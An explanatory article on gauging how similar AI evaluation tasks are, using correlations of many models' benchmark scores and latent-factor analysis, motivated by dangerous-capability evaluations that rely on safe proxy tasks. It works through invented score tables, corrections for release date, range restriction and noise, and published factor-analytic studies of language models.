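# Measuring task similarity through correlated model performance and latent capability factors

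## Why evaluators need a measure of how similar two tasks are

Evaluators can measure how similar AI tasks are by recording how well many models do on each one. Two tasks count as similar if the models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. A few latent factors, unobserved quantities that behave roughly like broad abilities, may account for most of these correlations. Psychologists developed the technique for human mental tests over the past century. Researchers began applying it to large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the early 2020s, once there were enough different models to compare.

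People who test AI models for dangerous abilities need a measure of task similarity because some of the tasks they care about are too dangerous to run. For example, a developer or a government institute may want to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a pathogen. They can't let someone try, so they run a safer task and reason from the result. The hazardous task is called the target task, and the safer one is the proxy task. How much evaluators learn about the target depends on how similar the two tasks are, and "similar" can mean several things.

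### The proxy problem

A realistic test of the target task may be too dangerous or unethical to run. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers from the US AI Safety Institute, gives the examples of trying to make a volatile substance, generating intimate imagery of people without their consent, and harming real people. Legal restrictions can also prevent testing. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the main categories it tracks and explained that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

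Evaluators therefore rely heavily on proxies. OpenAI describes its routine automated tests as measuring proxies for a dangerous capability, and it sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest a model has that capability. If a model stays below those scores, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers "precursors", meaning skills upstream of hazardous capabilities, and simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to copy itself across computers.

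*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes several tests, some convenient proxies and others closer to real-world misuse. On written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic also ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies for real-world scenarios" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. A 2024 pilot in a real laboratory found no benefit from Claude.

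The pilot is too limited to show whether success on paper carries over to lab work. It had eight participants and fairly basic protocols, and the people without Claude did surprisingly well too. It also used an older Claude than the written trial did, so a difference between the two results could come from the models as easily as from the tasks.

Evaluators who use one task to predict performance on another can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence about another even when the two look related, and that inexpensive early benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) may suggest a danger that stricter tests do not confirm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more concerned with underestimation. A proxy may be too narrow, and people using a model freely may find approaches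 that the evaluators never tried, in which case a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

With some proxies, evaluators can partly avoid the question of similarity. A model that fails a necessary step of the target task, or a task clearly easier than the target, will very likely fail the target too. But this reasoning only helps with models that fail the proxy, and NIST noted in early 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks. For a strong model, the evaluator has to use a proxy that should require the same skills as the target, such as synthesising a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. How well the result predicts performance on the target then depends on how similar the two tasks are.

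### Content, features and performance

The usual way to decide whether two tasks are similar is to ask an expert whether they require the same knowledge and skill. NIST recommends that scientific and national-security experts check chemical and biological proxies in this way. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI rates a set of virology troubleshooting problems as substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP, a set of textbook-like multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, partly because the virology problems target practical know-how. Such judgements are quick to make and work even for tasks that nobody has run. But they rely on the expert's sense of what a human would need, and a language model may reach the answer in a different way.

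Evaluators can instead list the features of each task, such as how much expertise it takes and which tools it needs, and compute a distance between the descriptions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of this kind. This approach makes the judgement explicit, though somebody still has to choose the features and decide how much each one counts.

Two tasks are similar by performance if the same models tend to succeed on both, whatever the tasks look like. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) measured this similarity across 27 tasks using 29 language models. The models are long out of date, but the result is still a good illustration. Correlations were generally strongest between tasks that a cognitive scientist on the team had labelled as needing the same ability, so content and performance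 often agreed. But TruthfulQA, a question-answering test labelled as domain knowledge, had scores that rose and fell with those on mathematics problems. The paper suggests that a model has to use reasoning to reject a tempting wrong answer that it has in memory. That may well be right, but evaluators can find the correlation in the scores without knowing its cause.

The main attraction of measuring task similarity through correlated model performance is that it requires no theory of what a task demands. It does require scores on both tasks from many models, and those scores don't exist for a target task that nobody will run. An evaluator can substitute a runnable test of hazardous knowledge for the target, but the correlation then connects one proxy to another, and the evaluator must still judge how the test relates to the real act.

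The evaluator may also have real results for one or two models. NIST describes an example in which a laboratory trial has shown that model A gives real help with synthesising a virus. If model B does much worse than A on written troubleshooting questions, the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This reasoning assumes that models with lower written scores also give less help in the laboratory, but in this example both results are known only for model A.

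### A small score matrix

The method starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task. The example below uses invented scores, in per cent.

| Model | Biology exam | Lab troubleshooting | Hazardous-knowledge test | Summarising documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 23 | 47 |
| B | 40 | 26 | 25 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 36 | 57 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 49 | 59 |
| E | 80 | 68 | 71 | 61 |

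The biology and troubleshooting scores rise from A to E. The hazardous-knowledge scores do too, except that C scores higher than D. The summarising scores mostly follow a different order. A is still the worst, but the best is B, which is second from the bottom on the other three tasks. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points for the two columns lie exactly on a rising straight line. It is 0.91 between the biology exam and the hazardous-knowledge test, and 0.36 between summarising and the hazardous-knowledge test.

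A latent factor is an unobserved quantity, inferred from the score matrix, that accounts for why scores on several tasks rise and fall together. In real work the analyst has to estimate where each model sits on it. Suppose here that the answer is already known, and that models A to E sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each score then splits into what the factor predicts and what is left over:

score = task average + slope × position on the factor + remainder

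On the hazardous-knowledge test, the average is 45 and the slope is 12. Model C, at position 0 on the factor, is predicted to score 45 but scored 57, a remainder of +12. Model D, at position 1, is predicted to score 57 but scored 49, a remainder of −8. The analyst decides whether to call the factor "biology" or "general competence", because the arithmetic does not determine its name.

A task's loading is how strongly its score depends on the factor. Analysts usually rescale all the columns to the same spread first, and with a single factor the loading is then the correlation between the task and the factor. In the invented table, the loadings are 0.99 for the biology exam, 0.98 for troubleshooting, 0.91 for the hazardous-knowledge test and 0.40 for summarising. A single factor on which nearly every task loads positively, as all four do here, is called a general factor.

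Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variation across models that the factor explains. For the hazardous-knowledge test, that share is 84 per cent. The other 16 per cent, which the shared factors do not explain, is task-specific variance. Some of it may be luck, and some may reflect real differences between the models, for example if C's training text included papers on pathogens and D's did not.

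That 16 per cent is enough to change how models rank. An evaluator who had only the biology exam results would have wrongly ranked D as more knowledgeable about hazards than C, despite the correlation of 0.91. The correlation is also very imprecise because it is based on only five models. Its standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.99.

### Spearman's factor and the quarrel over it

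The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the pattern has held up across many populations and sets of tests, and a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human scores.

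Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that this pattern could arise without any general ability. On his sampling theory, each test draws on many small mental processes, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. For example, one test might use processes 1 to 6 and another processes 4 to 9. The tests share three of their six processes, so if people vary independently and by the same amount on each process, and a score is the sum of the processes used, the correlation is 0.5. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a sizeable general factor, even though no single mental ability corresponds to it. Mutualism, a theory from the 2000s, explains the same pattern through development, with abilities that start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop.

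Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that causes it. Thomson's theory and mutualism accept a limited form of the regularity but deny that such a capacity causes it. Language models' scores may also be correlated because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and because later models tend to be better at everything.

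Scores on two tasks could be equally correlated across existing models whether one capacity drives both tasks or the tasks only share some of the abilities they require. The difference matters to anyone using one task as a proxy for the other. If one capacity drives both, a change in that capacity will move both scores. If the tasks only share some abilities, a developer could add or remove an ability that only the target task needs, which would change the target score but not the proxy score.

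A high correlation therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether a shared factor justifies substituting the proxy for the target when the target also has variance of its own. The second is whether the factor structure still holds for the model under test, which is nearly always newer than the models in the table and may have been built differently.

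## Correlating scores across models, and what inflates the correlation

The correlation between models' scores on two tasks depends heavily on which models are included. Two benchmarks might correlate at 0.9 across all models released in the past five years but at 0.5 across this year's best ones. Both figures would be correct, but an evaluator who relied on the larger one could badly overestimate how well one benchmark can substitute for the other when comparing the best models.

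### From two columns to one number

To correlate two columns of the score matrix, the analyst keeps only the models with scores in both. This step, called pairwise deletion, often leaves few models. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) compared its own test of language models with nine public benchmarks and had only seven to ten models for each correlation, because the leading developers had not published comparable scores. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. With pairwise deletion, each correlation in a table may also be based on a different set of models.

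Percentages need some care, because they squeeze differences near 0 and 100. A model that goes from 98 to 99 per cent has halved its errors, yet it gains no more points than a model that goes from 50 to 51. Analysts often undo the squeezing with the logit, where p is the score as a fraction:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as going from 50 to 67. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, allows for this by using ln((p − c) / (1 − p)), where c is the score from pure guessing. If the hazardous-knowledge test in the invented table had four options per question, c would be 0.25. Models A and B, at 23 and 25 per cent, would be scoring no better than chance, and the formula would give no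 value for them. The analyst would have to drop them or assign them a minimum value.

The usual coefficient is Pearson's. For each model, the analyst multiplies its differences from the average on the two tasks, then adds up the products across models. For the biology exam and the hazardous-knowledge test, the products sum to 1,680. The squared differences sum to 2,000 on the exam and 1,720 on the other test, so the correlation is 1,680 / √(2,000 × 1,720), or 0.91. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, and gives 0.90. Pearson's also gives 0.90 after a logit transform, because these scores all lie between 20 and 80, where the logit is nearly linear.

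Pearson's coefficient, usually computed on logits, is suited to predicting scores or extracting factors, since both depend on the size of the gaps between models. Spearman's is better when only the order matters, when the relationship is curved, or when one task has a percentage score and the other a chess-style rating. It doesn't need the logit, which never changes the order. It is less reliable near a floor or ceiling, where models that differ by a fraction of a point get different ranks and much of the order is due to chance.

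Subtracting the correlation from 1 gives a distance between tasks. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 1 for no relationship and 2 for exact opposition. In the invented table, the hazardous-knowledge test is 0.09 from the biology exam and 0.64 from summarising. A clustering program can use these distances to build a tree, joining the closest tasks first. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard. Ten fell into one block, and a test of tool use and a test of instruction following branched off separately. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) also compared twelve benchmarks, and one of them, BLINK, had a branch to itself.

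Two tests can both be close to a third by this measure but far from each other, which matters when an evaluator reasons through an intermediate test. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.8 with a hazardous-knowledge test, and that test correlates at 0.8 with the target task. The correlation between the proxy and the target could be as low as 0.28. If both correlations were 0.7, the proxy and the target might be uncorrelated.

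### Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI computed Spearman correlations between 15 benchmarks in its public database, keeping only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch's data page is inconsistent, with a caption that gives 17 benchmarks and a paragraph that swaps the two category medians. But *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch's newsletter summary of the same analysis, gives 15 benchmarks and the higher median for pairs in the same category.

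A rank correlation of 0.73 means, roughly, that two benchmarks put three out of every four pairs of models in the same order. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) reports an average of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks and calls it modest. But it uses a different coefficient, Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 0.52 also means the same order for about three pairs in four, so the two analyses found a similar level of agreement and described it differently.

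The median correlation between benchmarks in the same category is only 0.11 higher than between benchmarks in different categories. If a biology proxy correlates at 0.7 with a test of hazardous knowledge, this is therefore weak evidence that they share anything specific to biology, since a mathematics benchmark might correlate with the test just as strongly. Kearns argues more generally that a mathematics benchmark should correlate better with other mathematics benchmarks than with, say, geography trivia, because otherwise there is little reason to think it measures mathematical ability in particular. However, Epoch's categories are broad, and one of them, "other", isn't a subject, so narrower categories might show a larger gap.

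### Release date

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, and this alone can make scores on two tasks correlate. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years will therefore tend to correlate more highly with one another. Its data on METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and their rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

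A partial correlation estimates how far two tasks still move together among models of the same age. Take a correlation of 0.80 between two tasks, each of which correlates at 0.85 with release date. The formula is:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) / √((1 − r₁d²) × (1 − r₂d²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tasks, and r₁d and r₂d are their correlations with date. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Subtracting that from the observed 0.80 leaves about 0.08, and dividing by the 0.28 of variance that date doesn't explain gives a partial correlation of about 0.28. The two tasks looked closely related, but they would be only weakly correlated among models released at the same time.

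Adjustments on real data have had milder effects. Zhu analysed 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and found a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79 between the twelve benchmarks. A single general factor explained 74.5 per cent of their common variation. After Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, that share fell to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data are compatible with no effect. As a rough estimate for a typical pair, if each benchmark correlated with release date at about 0.69, as the general factor did, the partial correlation formula would reduce 0.79 to about 0.60.

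Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date. He fitted a curve relating score to parameter count for each of 19 reasoning tasks across 4,395 open models, then correlated the residuals between tasks. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Adjusting for date can remove real correlation as well as spurious correlation because, as Zhu points out, the trend over time includes real improvement. If one underlying ability drives both tasks and has grown steadily, the adjustment throws away much of the connection the analyst was looking for. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the case of one underlying ability a "deep" world, and contrasts it with a "contingent" one in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The distinction could matter a lot for a hazardous task, since in the contingent world there is less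 reason to expect progress on a skill that no customer is paying for.

### A narrower range of models

Correlations also shrink when the models being compared are close together in ability. Imagine a proxy and a target that correlate at 0.90 across all models, and a group of strong models whose spread on the proxy is only 30 per cent of the full spread. The correlation within that group follows from the range-restriction formula, where u is the ratio of the two spreads, here 0.3:

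restricted r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The answer is about 0.53. The formula assumes that the same straight line relates the two tasks in both groups, with the same scatter around it.

Suppose target scores across all models have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. The scatter around the line is then about 9 points. Among the strong models the scatter is still 9 points, but their target scores have a standard deviation of only about 10. Knowing a strong model's proxy score therefore reduces the typical error in predicting its target score only from about 10 points to 9. The proxy is just as accurate in points for the strong models, but it can't separate them, and they are the models the evaluator wants to compare.

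*BenchScope* (2026) reports correlations across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96 overall and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. The correlation stayed high among these larger models, but the overall correlation was unusually high, and 30 billion parameters is a loose definition of a strong model. Within the Qwen family the correlation was 0.97, probably because Qwen models come in many sizes and cover a wide range of ability.

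A narrow range may also explain an odd result in Krakauer's data. Correlations among eight well-covered benchmarks averaged 0.82, yet HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, correlated with MMLU-Pro at 0.04. MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out, so this pair leaves out the models that would have produced the widest spread of scores. Krakauer suggests that writing code and answering hard knowledge questions are nearly independent, but the low correlation could come from the choice of models as much as from the tasks.

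### Duplicate models and selective reporting

Many of the models in a large score matrix are variants of one another. Anyone can download an open model and publish a fine-tune (the same model with some extra training), a merge of several models, or a quantization (a compressed copy). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that treating these as independent models makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the most copied families.

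A score table with 100 rows might contain only 20 distinct models, each in five nearly identical versions. A correlation of 0.73 would have a confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.81 if it came from 100 independent models, but about 0.42 to 0.89 if it came from 20. The extra 80 rows add almost no information, but standard software will report the narrower interval unless the analyst specifies which models are related.

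Kearns reports that all the correlations among his 19 tasks, even one of only 0.11, are statistically significant because the sample is so large. A correlation of 0.11 needs roughly 320 independent models to be significant, and it isn't clear how many independent models his 4,395 leaderboard rows amount to. Kearns notes that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

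The simplest remedy is to keep one row per distinct model. This corrects the precision but doesn't necessarily lower the correlations. When Zhu reduced the 96 configurations to 89 distinct models, the general factor's share of common variation rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent.

Scores that developers report themselves can also inflate the correlation. Epoch AI found that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55 per cent over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Anthropic had reported 65 per cent. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings. If some developers choose flattering settings for every benchmark, their models will score too high on any two benchmarks being compared, which creates a correlation. Suppose the true scores on two unrelated tasks each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If developers' settings raise a model's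 scores by the same amount on both tasks, and that amount varies between developers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reported scores will have a correlation of 0.20.

Selective release can instead lower the correlation. A company may shelve a model that does badly in internal tests and publish one that is strong in at least one area. Models that are weak at everything then never appear in the table, though including them would have raised the correlation. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large this effect is, because the missing scores are private.

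### Noise lowers the correlation

Random error in the scores makes two tasks look less related than they are. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note that scores can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points when evaluators use different testing software.

The standard correction, which also goes back to Spearman, uses each task's reliability, meaning the share of the variance in its scores that is not noise. Analysts can estimate reliability by running the same models several times. The correction is:

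corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

With an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.80 for the proxy and 0.70 for the target, the corrected correlation is 0.80. This estimates how strongly the tasks would correlate if the evaluator could measure both perfectly. It overstates how well a real proxy score predicts, because that score is still noisy. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's true performance on the target should correct only for noise in the target scores, which gives 0.72.

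Noise lowers correlations most when the models have similar scores. An error of 3 points hardly matters when scores have a standard deviation of 20, because reliability is then about 0.98. When the standard deviation is 5, reliability falls to 0.64, and if both tasks are equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.80 shows up as 0.51. A low correlation among frontier models may therefore reflect a narrow range of scores, noisy tests or a real difference between the tasks. Repeated runs can help to rule out noise. Correcting for noise assumes that errors on the two tasks are independent, so it can't remove the inflation caused by a developer's habit of testing generously.

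### The correlation an evaluator needs

An evaluator testing a new frontier model usually wants to know whether it is more dangerous than its recent competitors, most of which are a few months older and almost as capable. The relevant correlation is the one among recent, strong models, calculated with one row per distinct model and the same test settings for all of them. Zhu similarly recommends that buyers compare models within a single release window.

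Published correlations usually cover every model with public scores, from several years and many sizes, because those are the data available. A broad sample also suits most researchers' purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose BenchPress system fills in missing benchmark scores, accept a mixture of test settings because they need only a rough estimate of a model's score. An evaluator can likewise use a broad correlation to judge whether a new model is likely to be far ahead of those from three years ago. But a broad correlation overstates how well a proxy ranks this year's models. Published correlations also almost always relate two safe benchmarks to each other, not a proxy to its target.

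Restricting the sample to recent models leaves few to compare. With ten models, a correlation of 0.53 has a confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the proxy is useful.

It is often better to fit the line on a broad set of distinct models and report the typical error in points for the most recent ones. Suppose the line predicts that a new model's target score is 15 points below the level that would cause concern, and the typical error is 9 points. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about one chance in twenty that the model is actually above that level. An evaluator can act on this figure more easily than on a correlation. The figure still depends on the line holding for the new model, which may score higher on the proxy than any model used in the fit, and correlations between benchmarks have changed over time.

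## Extracting latent factors from a table of benchmark scores

A table of 27 tasks has 351 pairwise correlations, too many to make sense of by eye. Factor extraction condenses them into a few columns of loadings. Researchers applying it to language models have reported anywhere from one to eight factors. They analysed different models and tasks, but they also used different extraction methods, which can change the number of factors considerably.

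### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method. It combines the task scores into a weighted sum, using the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible across models. The analyst rescales every column of the score matrix to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, computes the matrix R of correlations between tasks, and breaks it down like this:

R = U D Uᵀ

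Each column of U holds the weights for one component. The diagonal of D lists the variances of the components, called eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, and all other entries are zero. The components are uncorrelated. Because each rescaled task has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tasks.

For the invented table of five models and four tasks, the eigenvalues are 3.04, 0.83 and two others that total 0.12. The first component therefore accounts for 3.04 of the 4 units of variance, or 76 per cent. Multiplying its weights by the square root of its eigenvalue gives loadings of 0.99 for the biology exam, 0.95 for troubleshooting, 0.95 for the hazardous-knowledge test and 0.51 for summarising.

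The true loadings in that example were 0.99, 0.98, 0.91 and 0.40. PCA overstates the loading of summarising because a component is a sum of whole scores, so it includes some of the variation that is specific to summarising.

### Exploratory factor analysis

Factor analysis separates what tasks share from what is peculiar to each. Its basic equation is:

x = Λf + u

Here x is a model's list of rescaled task scores and f is its list of positions on the latent factors. Λ is the table of loadings, with one row per task and one column per factor, and u is the list of remainders. The method assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. If so, the correlations between tasks must have this form:

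R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Φ contains the correlations between the factors, and drops out if they are uncorrelated. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of task-specific variances, so the factors have to account for every correlation between two different tasks. With one factor, each correlation should equal the product of the two tasks' loadings. For the biology exam and the hazardous-knowledge test, 0.99 × 0.91 gives 0.90, and the observed correlation is 0.91. For troubleshooting and summarising, 0.98 × 0.40 gives 0.39, but the observed correlation is only 0.25.

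In practice the analyst knows only R and has to work backwards to the loadings. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe a common procedure called principal axis factoring:

1. Guess each task's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. A usual starting guess is how well the other tasks predict it.
2. Replace the 1s on the diagonal of R with these guesses.
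3. Find the largest eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the altered matrix, and convert them to loadings as in PCA.
4. Add up each task's squared loadings to get a new communality, and repeat until the values settle.

Another option, maximum likelihood, finds the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

Neither procedure can make up for a table that is too small. Principal axis factoring with one factor gives the invented biology exam a loading of about 1.03, so the factor supposedly explains 106 per cent of the exam's variance. Statisticians call this impossible result a Heywood case. It often means that there are too few observations or that the model is wrong.

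Maimon and colleagues ran both PCA and factor analysis (principal axis factoring) on the same scores, for 60 models on 44 tasks. The two methods agreed on the strongest dimension but much less on the others. To decide which was better, the team averaged each model's factor scores and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlation was 0.73 for factor analysis and 0.28 for PCA. But only 13 models appeared in both datasets, so the confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.30 to 0.91 for factor analysis and −0.32 to 0.72 for PCA. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly with the ranking than either, at about 0.86. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for factor analysis. The better reason to use it is that it separately estimates task-specific variance, which an evaluator needs to know when choosing a proxy.

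### Confirmatory factor analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, any task can load on any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tasks belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. Software then estimates the remaining values and compares the correlations they imply with the observed ones. This tests a theory more strictly, because a wrong theory can fit the data badly.

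Several indices measure the model's fit. CFI and TLI compare the proposed model with one in which no tasks are correlated, and values near 1 are good. RMSEA measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity, and SRMR is the typical gap between implied and observed correlations, so low values are good for both. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) uses typical thresholds of at least 0.95 for CFI and TLI and at most 0.08 for RMSEA and SRMR.

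Researchers mostly choose between four structures. In the equations below, i is a task, k is the group it belongs to, and g is the general factor.

| Structure | Equations |
|---|---|
| Single factor | xᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ |
| Correlated factors | xᵢ = λᵢfₖ + uᵢ, where the factors f correlate |
| Hierarchical | xᵢ = λᵢfₖ + uᵢ and fₖ = γₖg + dₖ |
| Bifactor | xᵢ = aᵢg + bᵢsₖ + uᵢ, where g and the factors s are uncorrelated |

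In a single-factor structure, one ability accounts for everything that tasks share. In a correlated-factor structure, tasks depend on separate abilities, such as mathematics and reading, and models good at one tend to be good at the other. A hierarchical structure attributes that tendency to a general factor, which affects scores only through the narrower abilities. In a bifactor structure, each task depends directly on the general factor and on a group factor, which covers what related tasks share beyond general ability.

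The hierarchical structure is a special case of the bifactor one. Substituting its second equation into its first gives xᵢ = λᵢγₖg + λᵢdₖ + uᵢ, which has the bifactor form but requires every task in a group to have the same ratio of general to group loading. A bifactor model can therefore always fit at least as well as a hierarchical one, so its good fit is only weak evidence that it describes the evaluated models correctly.

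Epoch AI found median correlations between benchmarks of 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them, which give a rough idea of how large the factor loadings are. In a bifactor structure, benchmarks from different categories share only the general factor, so a typical general loading would be √0.68, or about 0.82. The extra 0.11 within categories would imply a group loading of √0.11, or about 0.33. On this reading, the general factor explains about 68 per cent of a typical benchmark's variance and the group factor adds about 11 per cent.

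### Choosing the number of factors

The researcher has to choose how many factors to extract. The Kaiser rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single task does, but it tends to keep too many. A table of random numbers has no underlying factors, yet for one with 29 rows and 27 columns, random-matrix theory predicts about ten eigenvalues above 1, the largest about 3.5, and the rule would keep all of them.

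Parallel analysis deals with this problem by generating many random tables the same size as the real one. The researcher keeps the largest real factor if its eigenvalue is higher than the largest one in the random data, then compares the second-largest values, and so on. This rule is usually better, but Ilić and Gignac note that it gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. The Hull method weighs fit against complexity and stops adding factors when another would improve the fit only a little.

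### Rotation

Once the number of factors is fixed, infinitely many sets of loadings still fit equally well. This table shows two invented sets for the same four tasks:

| Task | General | Mathematics versus reading | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Geometry | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Summarising | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

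The left-hand pair of factors describes a general ability and a contrast between two kinds of task, while the right-hand pair describes two separate abilities. Both pairs imply the same correlations. For example, the correlation between algebra and summarising is 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.24 using the left-hand loadings, and 0.85 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.85 = 0.24 using the right-hand ones.

Rotating the factors by any matrix T with TTᵀ = I leaves the implied correlations unchanged, because replacing Λ with ΛT gives ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. No amount of extra data on these tasks could show which set of loadings is right.

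Researchers usually pick a rotation that makes the loadings easy to interpret. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each factor's loadings towards either large values or zero. This tends to break up a general factor, because it has large loadings on nearly every benchmark. Oblimin also aims for a simple pattern but allows the factors to correlate.

### Three factors from 29 models

Burnell and colleagues did the first study of this kind in 2023. They analysed early models such as GPT-3 and InstructGPT, using maximum likelihood and an oblimin rotation. They used the Hull method to choose the number of factors, which gave three, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Together they explained 82 per cent of the variance. But the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which the team attributed to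 the small sample.

Twenty-nine models are too few to settle a three-factor structure for 27 tasks. The analysis has to estimate 105 free values (81 loadings and 27 task-specific variances, less three for rotation) from imprecise correlations. With 29 independent models, a true correlation of 0.50 could easily be measured as anywhere from 0.16 to 0.73. These models also weren't independent, since nine were versions of GPT-3 or InstructGPT and eight were developed by Cohere.

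Three unusual models also strongly influenced the factors, which might have looked quite different without them. The two largest InstructGPT models, successive versions of one product, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for about 78 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variation there.

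Small samples are less of a problem when loadings are high, as many were in this study. The four tests of language modelling correlated with one another at 0.73 or more, but at no more than 0.37 with a set of school mathematics problems, so these models probably differed along more than one dimension. Burnell and colleagues also ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples, and it gave three similar factors. But it used the same 29 models, so it can't show whether the result would hold for others.

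### One dominant factor

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73. They expected a hierarchical structure with four abilities borrowed from research on human intelligence: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. The hierarchical model failed because it produced negative residual variances for two of the four ability factors, and a variance cannot be negative.

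The researchers then turned to exploratory methods. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.87, and one test had a loading of 1.07, which they took as a sign of instability. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They also allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share variance outside the factors. This model had a TLI of 0.98, though its RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly above their limit.

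The general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, calculated from squared loadings that sum to 7.87 across the 12 tests. Some later papers give 85 per cent, which doesn't match these loadings. The tests had a median reliability of 0.97, so noise made up only about 3 per cent of a typical test's variance. Most of the third that the general factor left unexplained must therefore reflect real differences between models.

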